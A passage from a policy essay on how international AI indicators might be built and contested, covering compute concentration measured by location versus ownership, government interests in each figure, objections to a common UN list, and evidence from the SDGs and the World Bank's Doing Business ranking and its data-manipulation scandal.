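The last row is inferred from Epoch AI's data, on the assumption that Huawei sells its AI chips almost entirely in China, where the 5% also includes chips from Nvidia and AMD.

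The European Union has one more cloud region than the United States, but Pilz and colleagues found that the United States has 17 times as much computing power. A count of regions gives a small site the same weight as a huge one. It is also the easiest measure to repeat, because the data come from cloud companies' public websites. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* bases its method on such a count, and the OECD has since automated and refined the data collection. An assessment that chose region counts for convenience would make compute look much more evenly spread than it does in the UN Panel's report.

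Counting by owner explains only part of the drop in China's share from 15% to 5%. The two datasets cover different dates and chips, and Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China anyway. Its 5% estimate also leaves out smuggled chips and foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent.

The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, probably more than any other leading developer, but owned very few of them.

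Counting data centres by location can hide foreign control. Richardson and colleagues collected information on 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their value, and 56% of the value of projects described as having AI uses. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. The United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored abroad, but control also depends on whether those laws are enforced and whether the companies cooperate.

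Even an accurate count of chips by owner leaves out the companies needed to make them. According to the UN Panel, several steps in the supply chain have a single provider with 80% or more of the world market. The Panel names ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and Nvidia in the United States for chip design. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, would barely show up in a table of clusters because it hosts little of the world's AI compute. Yet Pilz and colleagues report that China's difficulty in making or importing the most advanced lithography machines has severely held back its chip production.

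### A worked example

An assessment could condense these shares into the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one holder has everything and approaches 0 if a great many small holders divide it equally. The UN Panel's shares of compute and its counts of notable models in 2025 (59, 35 and 13, or 107 in all) give these results:

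| | United States | China | Rest of the world | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.75² = 0.5625 | 0.15² = 0.0225 | 0.10² = 0.0100 | 0.595 |
| Notable models | (59/107)² = 0.304 | (35/107)² = 0.107 | (13/107)² = 0.015 | 0.426 |

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same index value. That number is 1.7 for compute and 2.3 for model production.

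Treating the rest of the world as one country overstates both figures only slightly. If ten countries each had 1% of the compute, the index for compute would be 0.586. If each of the 13 other models came from a different country, the index for models would be 0.412.

Treating all American companies as one holder changes the index much more. Suppose Google has 25% of the world's compute, the next four American owners share 46% equally, and all other owners' holdings are too small to affect the index noticeably. The index among firms would then be about 0.12, equivalent to nearly nine equal owners. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could cite that figure as evidence of healthy competition, while a government that wanted richer countries to share their compute would prefer to cite 0.595.

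China could also choose between indicators. It accounts for 33% of notable models, 15% of computing power measured by location and about 5% measured by owner. Chinese officials would probably favour the first figure if they wanted to present the country as a leading AI power, and the last if they wanted to show American dominance.

A falling index can also mislead countries that have little compute. If the American share fell from 75% to 60% and China's rose from 15% to 30%, the index would drop from 0.595 to 0.46, while the rest of the world's share stayed at 10%. Those countries might still gain some bargaining power. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins argue in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* that countries which can choose between American and Chinese cloud systems have agency they lacked when one network dominated. But the index doesn't measure whether they get better terms,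 so an assessment would need to publish the shares beside it.

### What governments could do with the figures

People already cite the American share of computing power for different purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses it in a paper on what democracies should do, and calls the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. The UN Panel suggests improving global access to compute. Pilz and colleagues note that Washington could block chip sales to foreign projects that threatened its dominance. The same measure can therefore support national subsidies, calls for sharing or export controls. Predictions of how each government would use it are mostly inferences from its interests and other policies.

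The United States can present a high share of computing power by location as a success. It has less reason to welcome a count by operator, which would show other governments how many of their own data centres American law might reach. Richardson and colleagues describe American operators as a lever for governing AI abroad, in addition to export controls. Each use of that lever gives other countries more reason to look for different suppliers.

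**China** would probably support a general measure of dependence but resist an inventory of its own chips. It could use a high American share of computing power to argue that countries need an alternative, but a precise count of Chinese clusters would show Washington how well its export controls are working. The controls have changed who supplies China. Domestic companies had 41% of the Chinese market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia had 55%, down from the 95% it claimed before sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

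The European Union looks well supplied with computing power when it is counted by location, but dependent when it is counted by owner. Counting by owner helps European cloud companies. In March, 25 of their chief executives asked for ownership and "effective control" requirements in a planned EU law on cloud computing and AI, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the Anthropic shutdown a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to back companies such as Mistral AI, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Yet less than two weeks later the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. The EU seems to want both more independence and a secure place in the American supply chain.

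**Gulf states** would probably prefer a count by location. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are investing in AI infrastructure, and every machine on their soil would raise their share, whoever owned it. A count by chip designer would show how far their plans depend on American suppliers. They do have some leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists low-cost energy and critical minerals among the resources that could deter a supplier from cutting a country off, but warns that a country may be able to use that leverage only once before suppliers go elsewhere.

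Countries without large computing clusters have the clearest interest in an indicator that supports the case for sharing computing power or guaranteeing access to it. The World Bank estimates that the United States provides 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, lower-middle-income countries bought 2% of these US exports and low-income countries bought almost none.

The same measure could lead these governments to buy machines they don't need. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes a growing market in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others sell products that promise more national control. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) found Nvidia chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks. A government can therefore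 raise its share of computing power, counted by where the machines are located, and remain just as dependent on Nvidia. It would also have to find electricity, water and land for the machines.

Some proposed responses are cheaper. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependence at each step from minerals to applications and finds additional suppliers where feasible. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool enough compute to have a fallback if a supplier withdraws. For either plan, knowing a country's share of world compute is less useful than knowing which services would stop if its main supplier left.

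### Capability, secrecy and open models

Critics can fairly object that compute is a poor guide to capability. China hosted 15% of the computing power in the known clusters but produced a third of the notable models. Much of the world's compute is used for purposes other than frontier AI, such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers add up to about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Its estimate for Google implies a world total of about 20 million, so those developers used roughly 30%. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

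Compute is an even poorer guide to benefit, since a farmer in Kenya can get as good a crop forecast from a server in Ireland as from one in Kenya. Supporters can answer that they want to measure who is able to refuse service, and that a country may benefit greatly from AI until someone refuses it service. This is a good answer if the assessment presents the figure as a measure of dependence, but the critics are right if it publishes the figure as a ranking of national AI strength.

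Secrecy is harder to deal with. A list of data centres' exact locations and capacities could help someone plan an attack, and Richardson and colleagues found that some governments deliberately under-report sensitive projects. An assessment could leave out addresses and publish national totals in broad bands, a year late, or count only the public cloud regions that companies already advertise. Neither method fully solves the problem. In a country with one large cluster, the national total is that cluster's capacity, and a count of advertised regions leaves out private clusters, including those that companies use only for their own models.

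Open-weight models, which a developer can't revoke, weaken the link between owning machines and using AI. A hospital needs far less compute to run one than the developer needed to train it. If the ministry in Nairobi or Paris had built its service on such a model and run it on its own computers, an order like the one in June could not have switched it off.

Supporters of concentration measures can reply that the hospital still needs chips, and that if it rents them, the cloud company can cut it off. The hospital also depends on developers with large clusters for the next model, and they may decide not to release it. An assessment could therefore report compute for training separately from compute for running models, as Hawkins and colleagues did when they classified their 33 countries. In the nine countries that had chips only for running models, local hospitals could keep using open-weight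 models after a foreign developer withdrew, but they would have to rely on someone else's training cluster to replace those models when they became outdated.

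## The case against a common international list

The United States government is probably the most powerful opponent of a common list of AI indicators. This is uncertain because no government appears to have argued publicly against AI indicators as such, so the case against a list has to draw on what governments say about AI governance in general.

### Measurement as a step towards control

A common measure of dangerous AI needs a common definition of danger. Once officials have a definition, they can set a threshold, and a short addition to the text can then require companies that reach it to disclose, test or stop. None of these steps looks like a transfer of power, so a government that opposes such requirements has good reason to object to the common definition.

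Supporters of international governance describe a similar path. Secretary-General Guterres wanted countries to agree on how to "test systems, measure risk, and assign responsibility", according to the automatic transcript of the Geneva opening (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). In one appeal, he also asked large AI companies to measure and publish their use of carbon, water and land, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. Camelli and de Mooij propose a roadmap in which governments would negotiate the risk categories and disclosure thresholds together. Bahrain told the Geneva meeting that it is leading exploratory work for a study of a global AI treaty.

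The United States did not at first try to stop the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, and the American delegation did not demand a recorded vote on the AI resolution, though it could have. It demanded one that day on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

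A month later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* interpreted this as opposition to every multilateral initiative on AI governance. The same year, the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

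The Assembly voted on 12 February 2026 to appoint the Panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

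Kratsios went further at the AI summit in New Delhi that month, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" and that AI governance "must be local". In the published text of the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also complains that the Global Dialogue maintains "a general atmosphere of fear".

The tone was milder by June. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that month that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but that officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and "the identification of real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

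In Geneva in July, Katie Strickland of the White House told the Dialogue that AI's benefits depend on widespread adoption, which governments can encourage by using AI themselves and by building trust. She said that industry knows the state and direction of AI development and that government is not similarly informed. She concluded that only voluntary cooperation between the two is agile enough to work for AI security. The United Nations transcript, which breaks off when her time ran out, contains no attack on the Panel or the Dialogue.

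Judging by this record, Washington would oppose a list with UN authority. It might well accept a count of deepfakes or cyberattacks shared among governments it had chosen. It also does not object to measurement in general. In New Delhi, Kratsios cited "industry benchmarks" as proof that American AI services beat their competitors in nearly every application.

The objection correctly describes what many supporters of a list hope for, but it overstates how easily they could get it. Governments have had SDG indicators since 2017 and face no penalty for bad figures. The UN Panel can't prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is not a negotiation. Governments can also impose controls without an international measure, as Washington did in June when it cut foreigners off from Fable 5. The worry is most reasonable for frontier risk, where OpenAI's leaders have themselves proposed limits tied to a measurement,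 a closer link to rules about what anyone may build than an indicator of school attendance has ever had.

### One yardstick for unequal countries

Malawi's minister told the Geneva meeting that countries like his lack the scale of others, "yet we are expected to meet the same high standards". He listed unreliable energy, poor connections and the prohibitive cost of data and devices. His government already knows about these problems, so it would learn nothing new from a low score.

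A deeper problem is that the same figure can be good news in one country and bad news in another. Bahrain reported with pride that it had moved about 85% of its government's computing work to the cloud, and that it hosts Amazon's first cloud region in the Middle East. Mali's minister named control of data as his first concern and said that countries of the global South have a sovereign right to collect and store their own. If Mali moved 85% of its government's computing work to a foreign company's cloud, it might count that as a loss.

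Differences in record-keeping also distort comparisons between countries. The Dutch government's public register lists around 1,500 algorithms that nearly 350 public bodies use. An indicator that counted known government algorithms would make the Netherlands look far more automated than a country that used twice as many but didn't register them.

Governments that agree on this point still want different things. Pakistan's minister said every nation should chart its own path, but she also wanted countries like hers to help write the norms. The Dutch minister opposed "harmonizing away legitimate differences" but asked for common standards that let national rules work together. Kratsios used a similar argument to reject global governance altogether.

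When governments do accept a common list, they often protect themselves with clauses that make comparison harder.

| Clause | What it allows a government to do | What becomes hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Withhold a figure | Whether a gap hides a bad result |
| National circumstances | Explain a low figure by poverty, size or law, or set its own target | Which results count as failure |
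| No ranking | Object if the assessor lists countries in order | Who is furthest behind |
| Aggregate results only | Keep its own figure out of the report | Whether any one country improved |

The General Assembly resolution that adopted the SDG indicators in July 2017 describes the list as a "voluntary and country-led instrument", which countries would supplement with their own regional and national indicators. The 2030 Agenda, which contains the goals, says that reviews will take into account "different national realities, capacities and levels of development". Neither text forbids ranking countries. The Paris Agreement's stocktake assesses progress only in aggregate. It covers "collective progress" and does not grade individual countries.

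Clauses that make reporting voluntary and let the assessor publish only averages do the most damage in combination. Suppose five countries measure the share of their ministries that can audit an AI system, and the true figures are 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The true average is 40%, but if the last two countries do not report, the published average is 60%. The next year, the fourth country improves to 30% and starts to report, while the others stay the same. The true average rises to 42%, but the published average falls to 52.5%. With only the average to go on, outsiders cannot tell that it fell because another country started reporting, not because any country got worse.

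Without such clauses, though, some governments would refuse to take part, and a partial record is better than none. The objection also applies to capacity and adoption but hardly to task length, which is not a national figure. For capacity and adoption, an assessor should at least publish electricity supply and income beside each figure and avoid a single score.

### A slow list for a fast technology

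Work on the SDG indicators took 31 months, from December 2014 to July 2017. If an AI list took as long, the length of software task that leading systems can complete would grow by a factor of 2^(31/d) before the list was finished, where d is the doubling time in months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 31 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (slow end of the UN Panel's range) | about 22 times |
| 4 months (fast end of the range) | about 215 times |
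| 3.6 months (METR's November figure) | about 390 times |

If the trend continued at the fastest rate, systems that could do an hour's work when the talks opened could do nearly ten working weeks' worth by the end. The trend may not continue, but even at the slowest rate in the table, every leading model would have passed the agreed test long before the talks closed. METR, which can update its tests without government approval, had to add longer tasks twice in 2026.

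AI use also changes quickly. Guterres said in Geneva that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, admitted in June "how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be", according to UN Transcripts. Yet the UN Panel, whose members met two or three times a week, published its first report less than five months after its appointment, so an international body can work fast if diplomats don't have to agree on each line.

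One reply to the objection is that governments could fix the questions and let experts replace the measures. One question might be how long leading systems can work without help, and the experts would choose the tasks used to test this. When they changed the tasks, they would run the old and new versions on the same models for one edition, so that readers didn't mistake a harder test for a decline in ability. Measures of slower-moving subjects, such as the number of people offline, could stay the same for years.

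The reply answers most of the objection but creates a new dispute over who may replace a measure, a power much like that of the SDG custodian agencies. Some questions will also become outdated. The number of people who talk to a chatbot each week will be less informative if agents come to do most AI work without anyone chatting with them.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

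While the UN talks continue, the United States and China are each building their own group. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. The newcomers included the EU, Argentina, Kazakhstan and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the UN's Geneva meeting less than two weeks later.

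In July the State Department offered to fund three agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each, to build a Pax Silica platform that would certify the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speed up their shipment. The platform will start with Panama's ports and customs and may expand to other members. If it works, it could be better than any public dataset on the concentration of compute at showing where AI chips go. But its purpose is to move and secure goods, and Tanner and colleagues mention no plan to publish statistics. Experts at the July discussion they summarise complained that the initiative had no public framework or roadmap, so any plans it may have for measurement are hard to judge.

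China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Some experts in the Brookings discussion saw few African participants and thought the organisation was mostly for show. The 10 African countries make up more than a third of the signatories but less than a fifth of the countries in Africa.

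Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first founding member to approve it, out of 38 by then, and the organisation is not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

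*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official summary of the agreement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary does not mention measuring these qualities. China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and capacity building in the global South. Members may eventually ask for evidence that the capacity building works, and the organisation would then need indicators of its own.

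A country can belong to both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese agreement three weeks later. If both groups started publishing figures, Kazakhstan might have to report to both of them and to the UN.

### Indexes that nobody negotiated

Governments without an agreed list still want numbers, and they take them from whoever publishes them. At the New Delhi summit, a minister from the United Arab Emirates said that his country ranks first in Microsoft's report on AI diffusion, according to Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026). In Geneva, the minister from Côte d'Ivoire cited a "recent study" which found that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The consulting firm PwC published that figure in 2017, years before ChatGPT was released.

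Some indicators come from UN bodies rather than private organisations. Bahrain, for example, quoted its results in two indexes from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and its 18th place in the UN's index of digital government. But even the UN Panel relies on outsiders for its figures on leading models. For some widely used measures, it is easy to identify the designers, but information about funding is less complete.

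| Measure | Designer | Funding or interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion ranking | Microsoft | Sells AI services to the countries it ranks |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Has named Google and OpenAI among the index's supporters |
| Task length | METR | Relies on donations, and on developers for access to unreleased models |
| Compute ownership | Epoch AI | Relies heavily on philanthropic grants, and has also done paid work for OpenAI |
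| Global AI Governance Index | Fudan University | Is a Chinese state university |

None of these interests proves that a figure is wrong, but some have caused trouble. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of the funding only afterwards. Fudan University released its index in July at the Shanghai conference that the Chinese government helps to organise. A vice-president of the university said its reports show the "perspective and stands of China and the Global South", according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. A government in the global South that disagrees with China might not recognise that perspective as its own.

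An official list would not end private rankings. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which links universities and research institutes, has ranked countries on the SDGs since 2016, even though governments have their own indicators. The official list gives a country a figure to cite against the ranking and a chance to check estimates about itself before a UN agency publishes them. Microsoft has no obligation to let governments check its estimates before publication.

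Relying on these indexes instead of a common list therefore suits some opponents of the list much better than others. Private organisations can update a measure in weeks, which answers the objection that a common list would be too slow to change. But they can also rank Malawi on the same scale as Singapore, with no clause requiring them to consider national circumstances. The US government has less to fear from them, because Microsoft, Stanford, METR and Epoch AI are all American.

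## Whether an indicator changes what governments do

Everyone in the dispute over AI indicators, including opponents of a common list, assumes that measuring governments changes what they do. Researchers have tested this assumption on the SDGs, which carry no penalties or official ranking, and on the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries for well over a decade. The ranking had clearer effects than the SDGs, but it ended in a scandal over altered data.

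### How a number gains influence

An indicator can influence a government just by drawing attention to a problem. It can also show officials that their country is behind a rival, or affect which governments get money. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used parts of Doing Business when it awarded grants, so a government with a slow business registry could miss out on aid.

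An indicator's vocabulary probably takes the longest to affect what governments do. When officials in many countries describe a problem in the same categories, they may start to plan in those categories too. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how this happens. Tichenor, Merry and colleagues (2022) argue in *Global public policy in a quantified world* that whoever decides what to count also shapes what people know. Experts turn a political problem into a technical one, statisticians give it categories, and policymakers use the resulting figure in everyday decisions. What nobody counts "disappears", as the incomes of the richest did from Goal 10.

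In earlier work with Richard Rottenburg, Merry wrote about how indicators come to look like "taken-for-granted facts" while people are still disputing them. *Statistical capacity development and the production of epistemic infrastructures* (Tichenor, 2022) applies this to the SDG indicators on national statistics. One of them covers a country's ability to produce data on the SDGs, so a statistics office that put its own government's questions first could look less capable than one that put the UN's first. A UN statistician told Tichenor that it was a "conflict of interest" for statisticians to measure progress on a goal that benefited them.

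A disputed number also gains authority when other organizations use it in their own work. According to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Economic Forum, the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute all used Doing Business data in their own indexes. A minister who checked the ranking against one of those indexes would therefore have been comparing it partly with its own data.

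Tichenor's study relies on documents, meetings and 20 interviews. Such research can explain why people trust a number, but it can't show how much policy changes as a result.

### What the Doing Business ranking changed

Doing Business measured how quickly and cheaply a small or medium-sized company could deal with regulations, for example when paying taxes or registering. The World Bank put the first data online in 2002 and published the first full ranking in 2006. The Bank ranked countries to create pressure. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

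Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether governments made it easier to start a company after the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking began in 2006. They tracked four measures in 134 countries: the number of procedures, the days they take, the cost, and the capital an owner must pay in. All four improved more after the ranking began. But governments had already been cutting red tape, and when the researchers allowed for that trend, only cost and procedures still showed a break in 2006. Cost immediately fell by about 5% and procedures by about 2%, and both results passed only a looser statistical test than most researchers require.

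The Bank ranked all these countries at once, which left no unranked group for comparison. Anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006 could explain part of the change. The design could also miss a real effect, because the Bank introduced the ranking in stages and had already published lists of the best and worst performers in 2005.

Other evidence suggests that governments aimed at the ranking itself. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. Each reform also moved them further up the ranking, by about 1.03 places compared with 0.55, probably because the committees chose reforms that counted toward it. However, Doshi and colleagues don't know when each committee began, so some governments may have set one up after they had started to climb.

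Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals to test whether a country's Doing Business rank affects investors separately from the conditions it describes. Each read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy, including 7% growth and 6% inflation. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, investors who saw the better rank were 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw the worse one. Those who saw no rank were almost as willing as those who saw 30th place, so most of the difference came from the bad rank. The experiment suggests that governments had reason to fear a low rank, though it doesn't show that real investment follows the ranking.

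India's rank in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index became part of national politics. During his campaign, Narendra Modi blamed the governing party for the country's low rank, and as prime minister he promised to raise it from 130th to 50th and later to 30th. Officials drew up 46 proposals that closely matched the World Bank's indicators. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, and it ranked India's own states against each other. India later climbed thirty places in a single year. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have pursued reform anyway, but that the index helped determine which reforms he chose.

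World Bank evaluators found similar cases outside India. Indonesia, Morocco and Russia had set themselves target ranks, and Rwanda had written a Doing Business indicator into its national development strategy. These findings are evidence that governments responded to the ranking, but they don't show whether people in those countries were better off as a result.

### What the SDGs changed

The broadest evidence on the SDGs comes from a 2022 assessment by 61 scholars, who analysed more than 3,000 studies from 2016 to April 2021. They looked for changes in what governments and others say, in laws and policies, and in institutions. Most of the changes they found were in language. Governments cited the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews of their progress to the UN. Some governments had created coordinating bodies or reorganised ministries, but changes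 to laws were isolated.

The researchers found little evidence that governments had moved money because of the SDGs, either at home or in foreign aid, although some local governments had. *Implementation at Multiple Levels*, a chapter in the book that came out of the assessment, treats changes in budgets, investment and staff as a separate kind of effect, the one the researchers observed least.

Governments tended to pick the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) that suited what they were already doing. Paraguay adopted its 2030 development plan a year before the SDGs existed and never merged the two. South Africa adopted an energy plan four years after signing up to the goals and still expected coal to supply 59% of its electricity in 2030.

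The assessment's weaknesses could bias its findings in either direction. Many of the studies assumed that any change in line with the SDGs after 2015 happened because of them, which would exaggerate the effect. That makes the finding of little change in budgets more convincing. But there was little data on the poorest countries, and five years is a short time to rewrite laws and budgets. The assessment also covers the goals, targets and indicators together, so it can't show the effect of the indicators alone.

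Zeitschrift Vereinte Nationen (2023), a German journal on the UN, reviewed the book edited by Frank Biermann, Thomas Hickmann and Carole-Anne Sénit. The reviewer suggested looking beyond peer-reviewed research for a fuller picture, but agreed that the goals would need much more fundamental changes to deliver what they promise.

Later studies mostly agree. *The impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), by Bogers, Biermann and colleagues, traced 1.5 million hyperlinks among the websites of 276 international organisations. It found that organisations clustered more within their own fields, although the SDGs were supposed to bring different fields together. Divisions shrank only within the UN itself, according to Utrecht University's *SDGs have strengthened silos in network of international organisations* (2022). An analysis of website texts from 159 organisations also found that the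 goals had failed to advance policy integration (*Sustainable Development Goals fail to advance policy integration*). Links and website texts are evidence of what organisations say and whom they acknowledge, but not much evidence of what they spend.

van Zanten and Putintseva describe a study that scored the policies of 170 countries using 84 indicators. Only 21% of the countries had policies that actively supported the goals. This doesn't settle whether the SDGs had an effect, because a country could have had good policies without them, or might have had even worse ones. Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026), in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance*, call the whole agenda a "serious crisis". Two of those three also edited the 2022 book, and Biermann worked on the hyperlink study, so the agreement among these researchers is less independent than the number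 of publications suggests.

| Effect on | SDGs | Doing Business |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 176 countries had presented reviews to the UN | News stories in 2016 quoted officials on the ranking in 26 countries |
| Organisation | Some governments created coordinating bodies | More than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators |
| Laws and rules | Isolated changes | A small extra drop in the cost and procedures of starting a company |
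| Budgets | Scant evidence, except in some local governments | Doshi and colleagues did not test this |

The ranking may not explain the whole difference, because the reforms that Doing Business rewarded were also much easier. A minister can abolish a registration form in a week at almost no cost, while ending hunger takes money and many years. Even an official ranking of countries on the SDGs might have changed few budgets.

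### Goodhart's law and the end of Doing Business

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well when people use it as a target, because they find ways to improve the number without improving what it measures. Doing Business was vulnerable to this because it mostly recorded formal rules. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with surveys of companies, in which some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. That mismatch between rankings and firms' experience could have existed before anyone tried to improve their ranking, so it is only weak evidence for Goodhart's law.

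China's rank in the 2018 edition is a much clearer case. Machen, Jones and colleagues at WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the World Bank, reconstructed what happened from a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees (*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, 2021).

Chinese officials had complained since May 2017 that the country's 78th place in the World Bank's ranking didn't reflect its reforms. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. On 16 October the new edition was ready for the printer, with China in 85th place. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff test adding Hong Kong's data, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Staff also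 considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but that would have raised other countries too.

Staff eventually changed three data points. One concerned a Chinese law on loans backed by collateral, for which the team had earlier refused to give China full marks. Experts disagreed about what the law did, so staff could defend a higher score. When the report came out on 31 October, China was 78th again, although the change did not depend on business becoming easier there. A reader would have seen only the rank and not the disagreement behind it, which is the process Merry described.

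In the 2020 edition, staff also altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can look like payment for a better rank. UN agencies that run AI training programmes would face a milder version of this conflict of interest if they also measured the results.

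Georgieva said in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal* that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. They also said that their review doesn't imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their rankings.

Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank paused the *Doing Business* report. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) ended it, saying that trust in its research was "vital". In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls that he had already warned how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

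The episode is good evidence that states contest measures that affect them. Officials would hardly have lobbied for months over a ranking they thought harmless, and China had earlier led an effort to remove the ranks. But governments weren't solely responsible for the end of Doing Business. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization had attacked its treatment of workers, and the Bank eventually dropped labour rules from the index. According to the Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021), a campaign of 280 organisations had sought to end the report since 2014, arguing that it encouraged governments to weaken protections for workers and the environment.

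Machen and colleagues recommended written rules for changing a method, regular outside audits, and publication of the underlying data. An AI assessment could adopt all three before anyone has a reason to pressure it.

### An AI assessment with no ranking and no money

The UN Panel doesn't rank countries or award grants, but it can draw attention to a problem and give governments a shared vocabulary for it. If it reported every year on the ability to govern AI, ministries might start to use that phrase and perhaps set up units with that name. The record of the SDGs suggests that far fewer would hire people for those units. Campaigners could help, since civil society groups in several countries have used the SDGs to hold governments to their promises.

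Comparison with peers could put pressure on governments without an official ranking, because anyone can sort a table. But it needs a figure for each country, and the Panel's best-known figures on computing power combine all countries outside the United States and China, so Kenya can't use them to compare itself with Ghana. Clauses that allow only aggregate results would remove almost all of this pressure. The choice of rival also matters. In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th and varied only what they said about China. People who heard that China ranked high cared more about improving India's rank.

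The Panel also can't guarantee that funding will never depend on its figures. The Millennium Challenge Corporation began work in 2004, before the World Bank ranked any countries, and decided on its own to use the Bank's indicators. A donor or lender could do the same with a table of AI capacity, and governments would then have more reason to dispute each number.

Indicators of frontier risk would put most of the pressure on companies, because they describe the companies' products. A company might respond if its customers or investors cared about the result, much as governments responded to Doing Business, but the research on the SDGs and Doing Business does not test this.

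Governments would probably respond most readily to measures they can improve cheaply. Opening an incident database costs far less than building a power station for a data centre. But governments can also easily satisfy the cheap measures on paper, for example by setting up a safety institute with two employees and no access to any model. Developers are tempted to do the same, as the dispute over perplexity showed.

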